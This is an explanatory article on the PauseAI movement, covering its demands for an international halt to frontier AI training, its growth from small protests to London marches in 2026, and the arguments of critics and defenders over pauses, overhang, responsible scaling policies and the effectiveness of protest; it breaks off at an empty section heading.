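# PauseAI and its critics: the dispute over public activism for a pause in AI development

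## What is PauseAI, and who disagrees with it?

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants an international halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's until developers can show that such systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members most fear existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

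Some of PauseAI's opponents think its fears are misplaced. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who complained that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology". But many of PauseAI's sharpest critics accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some were working on the problem long before PauseAI existed. They question whether a pause is the right thing to demand and whether protesting outside offices is a sensible way to demand it.

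### The letter of March 2023

An open letter helped give rise to PauseAI. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Labs here are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.) Since nobody can directly measure how powerful a model is, the institute suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training it. The signatories also asked for independent audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research.

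More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No pause followed, and a year later the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in training larger systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the ethics of AI, objected that it amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of harms that AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning of extinction from AI for many years, wanted an indefinite halt. He argued that six months was far too short because learning to make a highly intelligent system reliably do what people intend might take decades.

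Meindertsma's movement took a position much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the letter's. He first became worried after reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and in 2023 he put his job as head of a software firm on hold to organise full time.

### What PauseAI asks for

The PauseAI proposal has three main parts:

1. Governments set up an international AI safety agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites.
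2. Developers may train general AI systems only if their safety can be guaranteed.
3. Developers may deploy a model only after establishing that it has no dangerous capabilities.

In the version that PauseAI's British chapter set out in 2026, the agency would decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. The veto is meant to give bargaining power to countries that expect others to keep the benefits for themselves. The chapter defers to other organisations on treaty texts and the details of enforcement.

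The training rule for developers is much stricter than the deployment rule. It requires a guarantee of safety before there is a model to test. Nobody can currently give that guarantee for systems well beyond today's, so in practice the rule would halt their training. The deployment rule is closer to labs' existing practice of testing finished models before release. PauseAI wants both rules because testing a finished model comes too late if making the model is itself dangerous.

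The letter set a minimum term for the pause and was addressed first to the labs. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until a condition is met, and only governments can grant it. Despite the name, such a pause could turn out to be permanent. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation PauseAI US, was blunt about this in an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She said she meant a global and indefinite pause, ideally under a treaty, and that if fifty years went by without progress on safety, people might have to decide not to build this kind of technology.

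The wording of PauseAI's demand has changed over the years. In May 2024 the protesters whom Gordon met would have let development continue if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations first. By early 2026 the goal stated in PauseAI's *About Us* was to pause frontier development "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". This is stricter, because a model can pass an evaluation without being proved safe, and a safe model could still fail the test of democratic control if a single company or government controlled it.

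Individual campaigns have made other demands. At a London march in February 2026, the immediate demand was that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause. The organisers' press release, PauseAI (2026), presented this as a first step towards binding international regulation. In November the German chapter rallied for an international agreement against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), the chapter wants Germany to open negotiations with other EU states and partners such as Britain. A ban on superintelligence overlaps a good deal with a halt to everything stronger than today's models, but some of PauseAI's critics want only the ban.

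The appeal to treaties has stayed constant. Governments signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Meindertsma called it a small first step and pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, as proof that states can do better. A marcher in London made the same comparison three years later.

### From five people to several hundred

PauseAI's first public action was a five-person protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. The first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year, drew two people. One of them was Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, who recounted this to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

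The movement spread across countries before it grew in any of them. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, listed protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023. On 1 November, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the AI Safety Summit. PauseAI's list of milestones includes this protest but doesn't give its attendance. Protests took place in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. At the one in London, Gordon counted about 20 people outside the science ministry. By the spring of 2025, the British chapter had still never had 50 people at a protest.

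On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people, by PauseAI's count, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm that AI already does, helped to organise the march. PauseAI's British chapter said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean perhaps 150 people came with PauseAI. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the marchers "We do not agree on everything", but said they agreed on slowing down.

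Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely publicised warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Signing up takes little effort, and the crowds of the following months were much smaller. About 90 people came to the German rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November. The French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. In *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, Boero (2026) connects this route with the chapter's demand for a treaty to stop the race.

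The largest action so far took place in London a week later, on 21 November, when PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Press reports support only a rough estimate of several hundred people, possibly a thousand. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both put the crowd at about a thousand, but neither explains where the number comes from. Mills adds that PauseAI described the march as its largest rally to date. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, confirms the organiser and the route but mentions only hundreds of people.

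The difference matters a little, because PauseAI UK's plans depend heavily on its rate of growth. In its 2026 progress report, *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter looks forward to protests that double in size every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, protests would reach about 700 by late November at that rate, so either version of the London count is roughly on track. But the chapter's larger hopes would require the same growth for years. It also hopes for 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers, and a reader on the forum LessWrong replied that reaching this number from a base of five to ten would take about six years at the same pace. By the same arithmetic, the march of a million people that the chapter hopes for would come near the end of 2032.

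### Who runs it

PauseAI is now a federation of national chapters. PauseAI Global starts and coordinates the chapters and provides their initial funding. They are then supposed to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. In early 2026, Fournes was PauseAI Global's chief executive and Meindertsma chaired its board. Miller directs the British chapter, which costs about £100,000 a year to run. Stop AI is a separate group with a similar aim and more disruptive methods.

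PauseAI lists PauseAI US among its national chapters, with Elmore as executive director, but the US group operates independently and works with the others only informally. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked at a think tank before she took up AI. She had also long been involved in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and was an early source of money for AI safety work. She had heard the arguments about AI there for a decade without working on them.

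The letter of March 2023 changed that, as did later opinion polls showing wide support for regulating AI. In a British poll later that year, 60 per cent endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). Elmore concluded that the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider open to serious discussion, had moved, and that public campaigning was the obvious next step. She expected others in AI safety to agree, but "people weren't as into it as I thought they were", she told The Inside View. So she began organising protests herself, starting with one outside Meta's San Francisco office.

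### Inside game, outside game

Part of the reason they were not into it is historical. By Elmore's account, people in AI safety assumed for at least ten years that the public could not follow the issue. They also assumed that politicians who heard about it would think them crazy, and that they would then lose whatever influence they had. That left them with two options, solving the technical problem themselves or winning over the people who were building AI.

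Campaigners call this kind of work the inside game, which means seeking change from within institutions, for example by taking a job at a lab or advising officials. The outside game is public pressure on institutions through protests and mass campaigns. AI safety had developed almost entirely through the inside game, in a small social world made up largely of EAs and of rationalists, the community around LessWrong, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Researchers at the labs had the same friends as the people most afraid of what the labs were making. Elmore compares this to climate activists and oil executives dating one another and going to the same parties.

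PauseAI's critics within this world fall into three rough camps. One opposes a pause, or at least the pause that PauseAI wants. Some in this camp would prefer a conditional pause, a commitment to stop only if AI crosses a stated danger threshold or a stated safeguard is missing. Others favour what the blogger Scott Alexander called a surgical pause, a halt timed for when it would do the most good. Elmore thinks nobody can know when that is. She also sees a presumption among libertarians, EAs and rationalists that people may build what they like until someone gives an overwhelming reason to stop them, whereas she puts the burden of proof on the builders.

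A second camp would welcome a pause but has doubts about protest. Some find protesting embarrassing, or believe that a small turnout makes the movement look weak. Others would wait for a "warning shot", a survivable AI accident serious enough to alarm everyone, because they expect the public to mobilize afterward without much help.

The remaining camp puts its effort into labs or policy organisations and worries about PauseAI's effect on that work. Elmore says some of them have complained to her privately that her confrontations with the labs could hurt an organisation that needs to stay on good terms with them.

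One person can belong to two of these camps, and Elmore says the complaint just mentioned often comes from people who do not otherwise disagree with her. She also claims that many organisations reputed to oppose PauseAI do not oppose it. She names none of them and has an interest in the claim, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

PauseAI combines public activism with ordinary lobbying of the kind associated with the inside game. In August 2025 its British chapter gathered signatures from more than 60 politicians for an open letter to Google DeepMind. That December it helped bring about a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament, where the speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, a principal architect of the EU's AI Act.

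PauseAI also has supporters in AI safety. Several well-known figures in the field, among them Connor Leahy and David Krueger, spoke at its first training conference in June 2025, and the movement announces its protests and publishes its progress reports on the forums where effective altruists and rationalists argue. When PauseAI UK appealed for money there in 2026, one reader judged a donation highly effective by the movement's own standards. The appeal had raised about £5,000 by then.

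## Is a global pause the right thing to demand?

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, devoted a week to this question. In *Debate series*, Ben West (2023) invited a group of writers to argue about the value of campaigning for a pause. He thought the letter of that March was unlikely to stop anything but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk. Nearly all the participants believed AI could be very dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether it would make the world safer.

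Elmore argued for PauseAI's proposed global and indefinite pause. She thinks companies should bear the burden of proof, and under the pause a company could not build its product unless it could show that the product was safe.

Elmore also thought governments could enforce a pause, at least for now. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, Nvidia has a near monopoly on the chips, and few companies can afford enough of them, so governments would have only a few companies to monitor. She admitted that these chokepoints might not last, which she saw as a reason to start early.

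Elmore also considered the slogan "Pause AI" hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, because a legislature that got the details wrong would probably still slow development down and give researchers more time. "Regulate AI" can mean many conflicting things, and "Align AI" needs an explanation that most listeners will get slightly wrong, so legislators could turn either into a bad law. She deliberately left the details of a pause to the legislature because she thought campaigners should say what a law should achieve rather than draft it.

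### The pause that governments would actually adopt

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that campaigners have to defend the pause that governments would probably adopt, which may be very different from the ideal one. She did not expect a treaty that included every important country, because each would have much to gain, economically and militarily, by staying out or by signing and cheating. That would leave a pause in only some countries, such as the United States and some of its allies.

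Belrose expected such a pause to go badly. Illegal labs would open in the pausing countries and rent computing power abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign labs, often remotely. Governments outside the agreement would see a chance to get ahead, and as they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume development in a hurry.

These are reasons to oppose a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops while others continue, but PauseAI does not ask for one. Some of Belrose's readers defended a national pause as a stop-gap while governments negotiated something wider. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she replied that calling it a stop-gap does not guarantee that anything will follow, and asked whether it would be worse than nothing if nothing did. PauseAI can avoid this problem by continuing to call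 for a treaty. A government can offer to stop on condition that its rivals stop too, and if the talks fail, it will not have fallen behind by stopping alone.

But Belrose opposed a global pause as well. She feared that any body strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. The price of computing power has halved every two or three years since 1945. Better algorithms also reduce the amount needed, and one estimate for image recognition had it halving every nine months. At that rate, it would fall about ten-thousandfold in a decade. Eventually a small group could train a dangerous model on cheap machines, and a government trying to prevent this would have to watch everybody. Barnett thought a ban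 lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

A critic of this argument replied that people and governments would give up on a pause long before they accepted a police state. That seems right, and it makes PauseAI's campaign less likely to lead to tyranny, but it also makes a pause less likely to last the fifty years that Elmore is willing to consider.

Belrose's other main objection was that a pause would damage the research it is supposed to make time for. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, these researchers had no general system to experiment on, and Belrose thought much of their theorising from those years had been useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring those conditions back. Elmore believes nearly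 the reverse, writing in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, once outside regulators have real power.

The strength of Belrose's objection depends on when the pause starts. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, and they would have missed what they have since learned from stronger ones. A pause that began today would give them time to study those stronger models.

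### Hardware overhang

A pause on training does not stop chips and algorithms from improving. When it ends, developers can use several years of improvements at once, and the next models may be far more capable than the last. This stock of unused computing power and better algorithms is called a hardware overhang. Belrose pointed out that chip performance for a given price had doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in such sudden jumps, because people would have no chance to find and correct mistakes along the way.

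Elmore called overhang the one major potential harm of a pause, and said it could conceivably be great enough to rule a pause out. She worried most about algorithms, because they are harder to regulate than chips. Her suggested remedies included letting the permitted amount of computing power rise on a fixed schedule, so that no large stock builds up, and having governments control chip production more tightly. She still expected a pause to gain more in research time than it lost through overhang.

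A broader pause would leave less of an overhang. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the largest funder of AI safety work, described one in *We're Not Ready* (2023). It would cover both the manufacture of the chips most useful for large training runs and algorithmic advances that could contribute significantly to more capable AI. Developers could resume once they saw how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would pause again before going beyond that. Karnofsky thought it plausible that the world should spend decades stopping and starting in this way. His version answers much of Belrose's objection, but it would be harder to achieve, since ordinary computers and scientific research depend on many of the same chips.

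Overhang is most dangerous when a pause ends on a fixed date or collapses. PauseAI intends its pause to end only when developers can show that the next system is safe, however large the jump in capability. Belrose's argument therefore depends on her prediction that politics, rather than safety research, would decide when the pause ended.

### What a delay costs

Belrose put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of her essay on LessWrong, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, answered that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that anyone who gives AI a significant chance of causing one has already met much of the burden. Barnett was unpersuaded by the arguments for catastrophe, which he found abstract and remote from how real systems behave. He preferred to start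 from a presumption in favour of innovation.

Barnett later put numbers on this presumption in a reply to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), which invited EA Forum users to make the case against the movement. He argued that advanced AI would probably bring cures and prosperity, and that people suffer and die for every year these are delayed. He would reject a five-year delay that reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the reduction were something like 10 points.

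About 8 billion people are alive. If an existential catastrophe killed them all, reducing the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as in Barnett's first case, would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Reducing it by 10 points, as in his second, would save 800 million. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume that AI would have prevented one in ten of these deaths, a five-year delay would lose 30 million lives. On that assumption, the delay would save more lives than it loses only if it reduced the risk by more than 0.375 points, which is far more than the reduction in Barnett's first case and far less than in his second.

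The result changes a great deal if we also count the people who would never be born after an extinction:

| Lives lost in a catastrophe, present and future | Reduction in risk at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (only people now alive) | 0.375 points |
| 800 billion | about 0.004 points |
| 3 trillion | 0.001 points |

With more than 3 trillion lives at stake, even the trade that Barnett rejects is worth making. One of his opponents in the thread quoted Nick Bostrom, who had calculated that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Barnett asked how many effective altruists believe this literally, and suspected from the votes against his other comments that a fair number do. He wanted to give distant benefits less weight because nobody can predict them well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected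 that a fixed yearly discount has absurd consequences. At half a per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of a life today, and our ancestors should have traded away all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. The two came close to agreeing on a discount rate that rises during the years of rapid change around advanced AI and falls afterwards.

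One can also estimate the harm of delay without deciding how many future people to count. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, supposed that dangers other than AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war, carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would largely remove them. Waiting ten years would then add one percentage point of risk. If AI built now carries a 10 per cent risk, the wait is worthwhile only if it brings that figure below 9 per cent. A five-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk from AI by half a percentage point, which happens to be close to the 0.4 above.

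By either calculation, someone who thinks a five-year delay would reduce existential risk by one percentage point should favour it. Two of PauseAI's defenders in the 2024 thread estimated a reduction of about 10 percentage points or more. Barnett found so large an effect implausible. This disagreement over the size of the reduction matters more than the one about future generations, but neither side had much evidence beyond its own judgement.

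### Now or later

Carl Shulman, an influential thinker about advanced AI, objects instead that a pause in the near future would come too early. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, he explained why he had not signed the letter of March 2023. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can automate AI research. At that point, having six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference, and clear evidence of danger would make governments much more willing to act. Pausing earlier might use up the willingness to pause at that stage.

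Shulman also worried that if only the most safety-conscious companies paused, the least concerned would gain influence, and that the same would happen between countries. His best case was an international deal to regulate the pace of progress during the critical period, and his worst case was a very close race between companies. He said he "might have a different view" of a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. But he put an early pause far down the list of things he would ask of politicians, below intensive alignment research and government supervision of the labs.

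In June 2025, Elmore and Denkenberger disagreed about what Shulman had meant. The exchange took place in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread that Elmore had kept on the EA Forum since 2022. Denkenberger cited Shulman as someone who thought a pause would increase overall risk. Elmore answered that Shulman had recently written to her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. Denkenberger then quoted the interview at length and concluded that Shulman might support a universal pause but would rather have it later. Elmore is right that Shulman's worry about who gains concerns partial pauses, but Denkenberger's reading also has support, because Shulman's argument about timing applies to a global pause too.

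Elmore doubted in 2023 that anyone would recognise the right moment for a pause, and argued that a halt just short of superintelligence would be precarious because a single breach would be enough to cross the line. She also argued that people who want a pause at any time have to start asking now, because winning support takes an unknown number of years. She rejected the idea that the world gets only one chance, because she expected a pause to become more popular as people grew used to it. The last two points are good reasons to campaign early, but they do not show that the pause itself should begin early. A campaign for a treaty that took effect at an agreed threshold would satisfy most of what Shulman says.

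### Targeted rules and conditional pauses

Several contributors to Eevee's thread complained that PauseAI had not said clearly enough what it wanted to stop. One asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, how much understanding would be enough to end the pause, and how researchers would gain that understanding without models to study. He also feared that a ban on large language models might push companies towards riskier ways of building AI.

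Marcus Abramovitch argued that a pause is an inefficient form of regulation. Nearly all rules slow an industry down, he wrote, but a pause does nothing else. A register of models and chips, compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities, or security standards to prevent model theft would slow development too, but would also bring some other benefit. Greg Colbourn replied that none of these rules matters unless somebody has to stop when a test reveals a danger. This is a strong reply, but it supports only a conditional pause, which would begin when a test reveals such a danger.

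Labs had already begun to offer conditional pauses through responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Under these self-imposed rules, a lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities as it scales up. If they reach a threshold for which it lacks the required safeguards, it stops training or releasing more capable models until it has them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended this approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed pause campaigns but found their demand nebulous. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs.

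Activists and many of Hubinger's readers were unhappy with this. Some campaigners complained that people who privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop were publicly endorsing a policy that let it continue. One reader feared that politicians would think too highly of RSPs. Others objected that tests can only cover dangers somebody has thought of, and that the policies were based on the assumption that the next few steps were safe. One reader would not rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction from each tenfold increase in training computation, and pointed out that this meant 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger conceded that adequate tests of safety, as opposed to capability, did not yet exist. He hoped that researchers would develop them and that governments as well as labs would adopt good RSPs.

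The voluntary commitments have since become weaker. In its first RSP, Anthropic said that the dangers of other companies' models would not justify catastrophic risk from its own. A later reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* noted that the RSP's second version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold. Another reader quoted Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, as saying it "was never the intent" for RSPs to be a promise to pause regardless of what others did.

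Anthropic's exception follows from Belrose and Shulman's argument against unilateral pauses, that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead. But if that argument is sound, no lab's own policy can be relied on to make it stop while its competitors continue. PauseAI has said from the start that governments would have to impose a pause. Another reader, looking back, thought the slogan was wrong about voluntary RSPs but might be roughly right about RSPs made compulsory by international regulation.

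### How many effective altruists want a pause?

Two months after his exchange with Elmore, Denkenberger asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI. Only 39 people voted. Some 26 per cent wanted to pause now in some form, and another 13 per cent wanted human-level AI never to be built. Another 21 per cent would pause if a particular event occurred or AI crossed a threshold, while 31 per cent preferred some other kind of regulation. Five per cent were neutral, and 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI in a safer American lab.

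So about 60 per cent favoured some kind of halt, but fewer than 40 per cent wanted one immediately. Denkenberger warned that the sample could be badly biased, and the 26 per cent amounts to ten people. The scale also ranks a unilateral pause as a stronger version of a global one, although many people who would accept a global pause think a unilateral one is dangerous. In a separate question with 27 votes, at least two-thirds considered it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a companion survey of about 30 rationalists, found a preference for a global pause now or soon and strong opposition to never building human-level AI. These polls cannot establish what either community thinks, but they give little support to the idea that most of PauseAI's critics in those communities want faster AI development.

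### The labs' own proposals

By September 2026, leaders of several labs had publicly supported slowing AI development. That month, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

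In February PauseAI's marchers in London had asked the heads of the labs to support a pause publicly, and this was a step in that direction. But a slowdown lets labs keep training stronger models, which PauseAI wants to stop, and a chief executive's statement is not binding. The timing fits both Shulman's prediction that willingness to act would grow as AI became more powerful and Elmore's view that support has to be built over years.

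OpenAI went further on 30 November. According to The Next Web, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each lab show that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Developers would therefore bear the burden of proof at each limit, as Elmore wants.

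This is a conditional pause, and it differs from PauseAI's demand in when it applies and who decides. PauseAI would halt training at today's level, whereas OpenAI's plan would let labs continue up to the first limit, and the limits would change over time. The agreement would be among the labs, while PauseAI wants governments to make the rules and an international agency to decide when it is safe to go on. "Adequate safeguards" is also a lower standard than proof of safety and democratic control. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it.

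## Do protests and public campaigns help or hurt?

Elmore argued in 2023 that if enough constituents ask elected politicians to restrain AI companies, the politicians have a reason to act and some protection against the industry's lobbyists. She also expected public pressure to help people working on the inside, because a lab that could then refuse an independent evaluator access to its models might beg for an evaluation once the public distrusted it.

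Elmore also relies on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. She had been involved in animal advocacy, where one group celebrated the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a meat-substitute company while another attacked Tyson on social media. More radical activists broke into factory farms at night. In her view, companies make concessions to the polite groups partly because dealing with the others would be worse. AI safety had many polite groups and hardly any others, so she expected the demand for a pause to make licensing or compulsory testing look moderate. She would leave the drafting of legislation to legislators, so campaigners could start at once.

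Elmore admits it is hard to prove what caused social change, but cites the campaigns for women's suffrage, against drunk driving and for the prohibition of alcohol. Prohibition is an awkward example, because the campaigners won a national policy that the United States repealed after thirteen years.

### What the polls show

In the week after the March 2023 letter, the pollster YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. A poll that August found 58 per cent support for a six-month pause, which is far shorter than the indefinite pause Elmore wants. One participant in Eevee's thread added that people can favour slowing AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

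Agreeing with a pollster also takes no effort. In one survey from the same period, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. A researcher who studied AI protests that year replied that equally few named Medicare or Social Security, and nobody concludes that Americans don't care about those. That is a fair point about the survey question, but politicians are afraid to cut Medicare because they expect its supporters to vote against them, and in 2023 they had no such reason to fear opponents of AI.

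One of the models for PauseAI's British chapter is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks with calls from people whose jobs depended on sugar. For this kind of pressure, a few thousand persistent volunteers may be more effective than a lukewarm majority. British opinion has moved towards regulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 per cent said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. But that is support for rules in general, which a government could satisfy without pausing AI development.

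### Lessons from genetically modified crops

This researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, surveyed six historians, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The case is encouraging for PauseAI because the protesters beat a rich industry without large crowds and without a disaster caused by the crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Supermarkets dropped the products, several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and from 1999 Europe had a de facto moratorium on new approvals. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

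Much of this had causes outside the protesters' control. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep frightened people about food and biotechnology, although neither involved GM crops. Green parties sat in several governments. Each country could impose its own ban without waiting for a treaty, whereas PauseAI needs rival powers to agree to pause a technology they consider strategically important. Shoppers lost little by avoiding GM food, and a supermarket is easier to boycott than a lab. The researcher concluded that a pause was unlikely in the short run, mainly because protesters had no political allies who wanted one.

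In 2023, one researcher could not name a single policymaker who clearly supported a pause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, though it is still a long way from passing.

### What experiments say about radical tactics

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested public reactions to protest in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group that either marched peacefully or committed crimes such as breaking into a testing laboratory. Average support for the group was 3.07 when it marched and about 2.6 when it broke the law. The researchers found similar drops for protests over racism and against Donald Trump. A PauseAI volunteer objected that people can dislike a group and still support its cause,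 and that what matters for a movement is support for the cause and the number of new activists. The objection is reasonable in principle, but in the Trump experiment support for the cause also seems to have fallen.

Violence can even help the other side. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg had 800 people read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. Participants who read that the anti-racists used violence thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

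Radical groups may nevertheless help moderate ones. In two further experiments with 2,772 participants, the same three researchers found in 2022 that people supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more after reading about a radical one in the same movement. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, sees a similar effect in Insulate Britain's roadblocks, according to Transformer. The roadblocks were unpopular, and the group itself said they had failed, but the Lab believes that they drew attention to home insulation and that more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

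These results support Elmore's argument less than they seem to. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics produced the benefit and a radical agenda alone did not. PauseAI has a radical agenda but moderate tactics, such as legal marches and letters to legislators. This evidence suggests that its marches won't lose it much support or help the moderates much. All of these experiments measured what people thought just after reading a short text about a familiar cause, so they are weak evidence about votes or about opinion on an unfamiliar subject like AI.

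Tests of AI messages are rarer. In an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, people who had seen media coverage of existential risk from AI were more likely to support a pause, but the experiment did not test protests. PauseAI's evidence from the street is informal. A volunteer who hands out flyers estimated that between a quarter and a half of passers-by were open to the idea that AI could cause extinction, and that most of the others paid more attention to unemployment or deepfakes.

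When a critic on LessWrong asked Elmore for evidence that small protests do more good than harm, she replied that no good dataset exists and that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another user disagreed, citing German protests he had joined against a railway station and an internet copyright law, which were large almost from the start. He thought that a movement that stays small for many months seldom takes off. Elmore's protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people. PauseAI's defenders answered that an organisation must exist before a shock to take advantage of it, as the German environmental movement did after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rush of British sign-ups in September 2026, after alarming news about AI, fits their account fairly well.

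### Results and possible results

Some of PauseAI's achievements can be counted. Sixty-three British politicians signed its letter of August 2025, which criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Several signatories later spoke in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI helped arrange. In Germany, 150 professors signed the local chapter's petition.

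It is much harder to say whether any of this changed a company's behaviour. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, and PauseAI UK emphasises the timing. But *TIME* had also publicised the lapse, and Google may have intended to cooperate anyway.

Stop the AI Race, a separate protest group, suggests a similar connection. Its main demand outside Google DeepMind in September 2025 was that the company agree to pause if every other lab did. SFist (2026) reports that the group points to what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos four months later, that he was open to this, though he may have been open to it before anyone protested.

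### Racing and party politics

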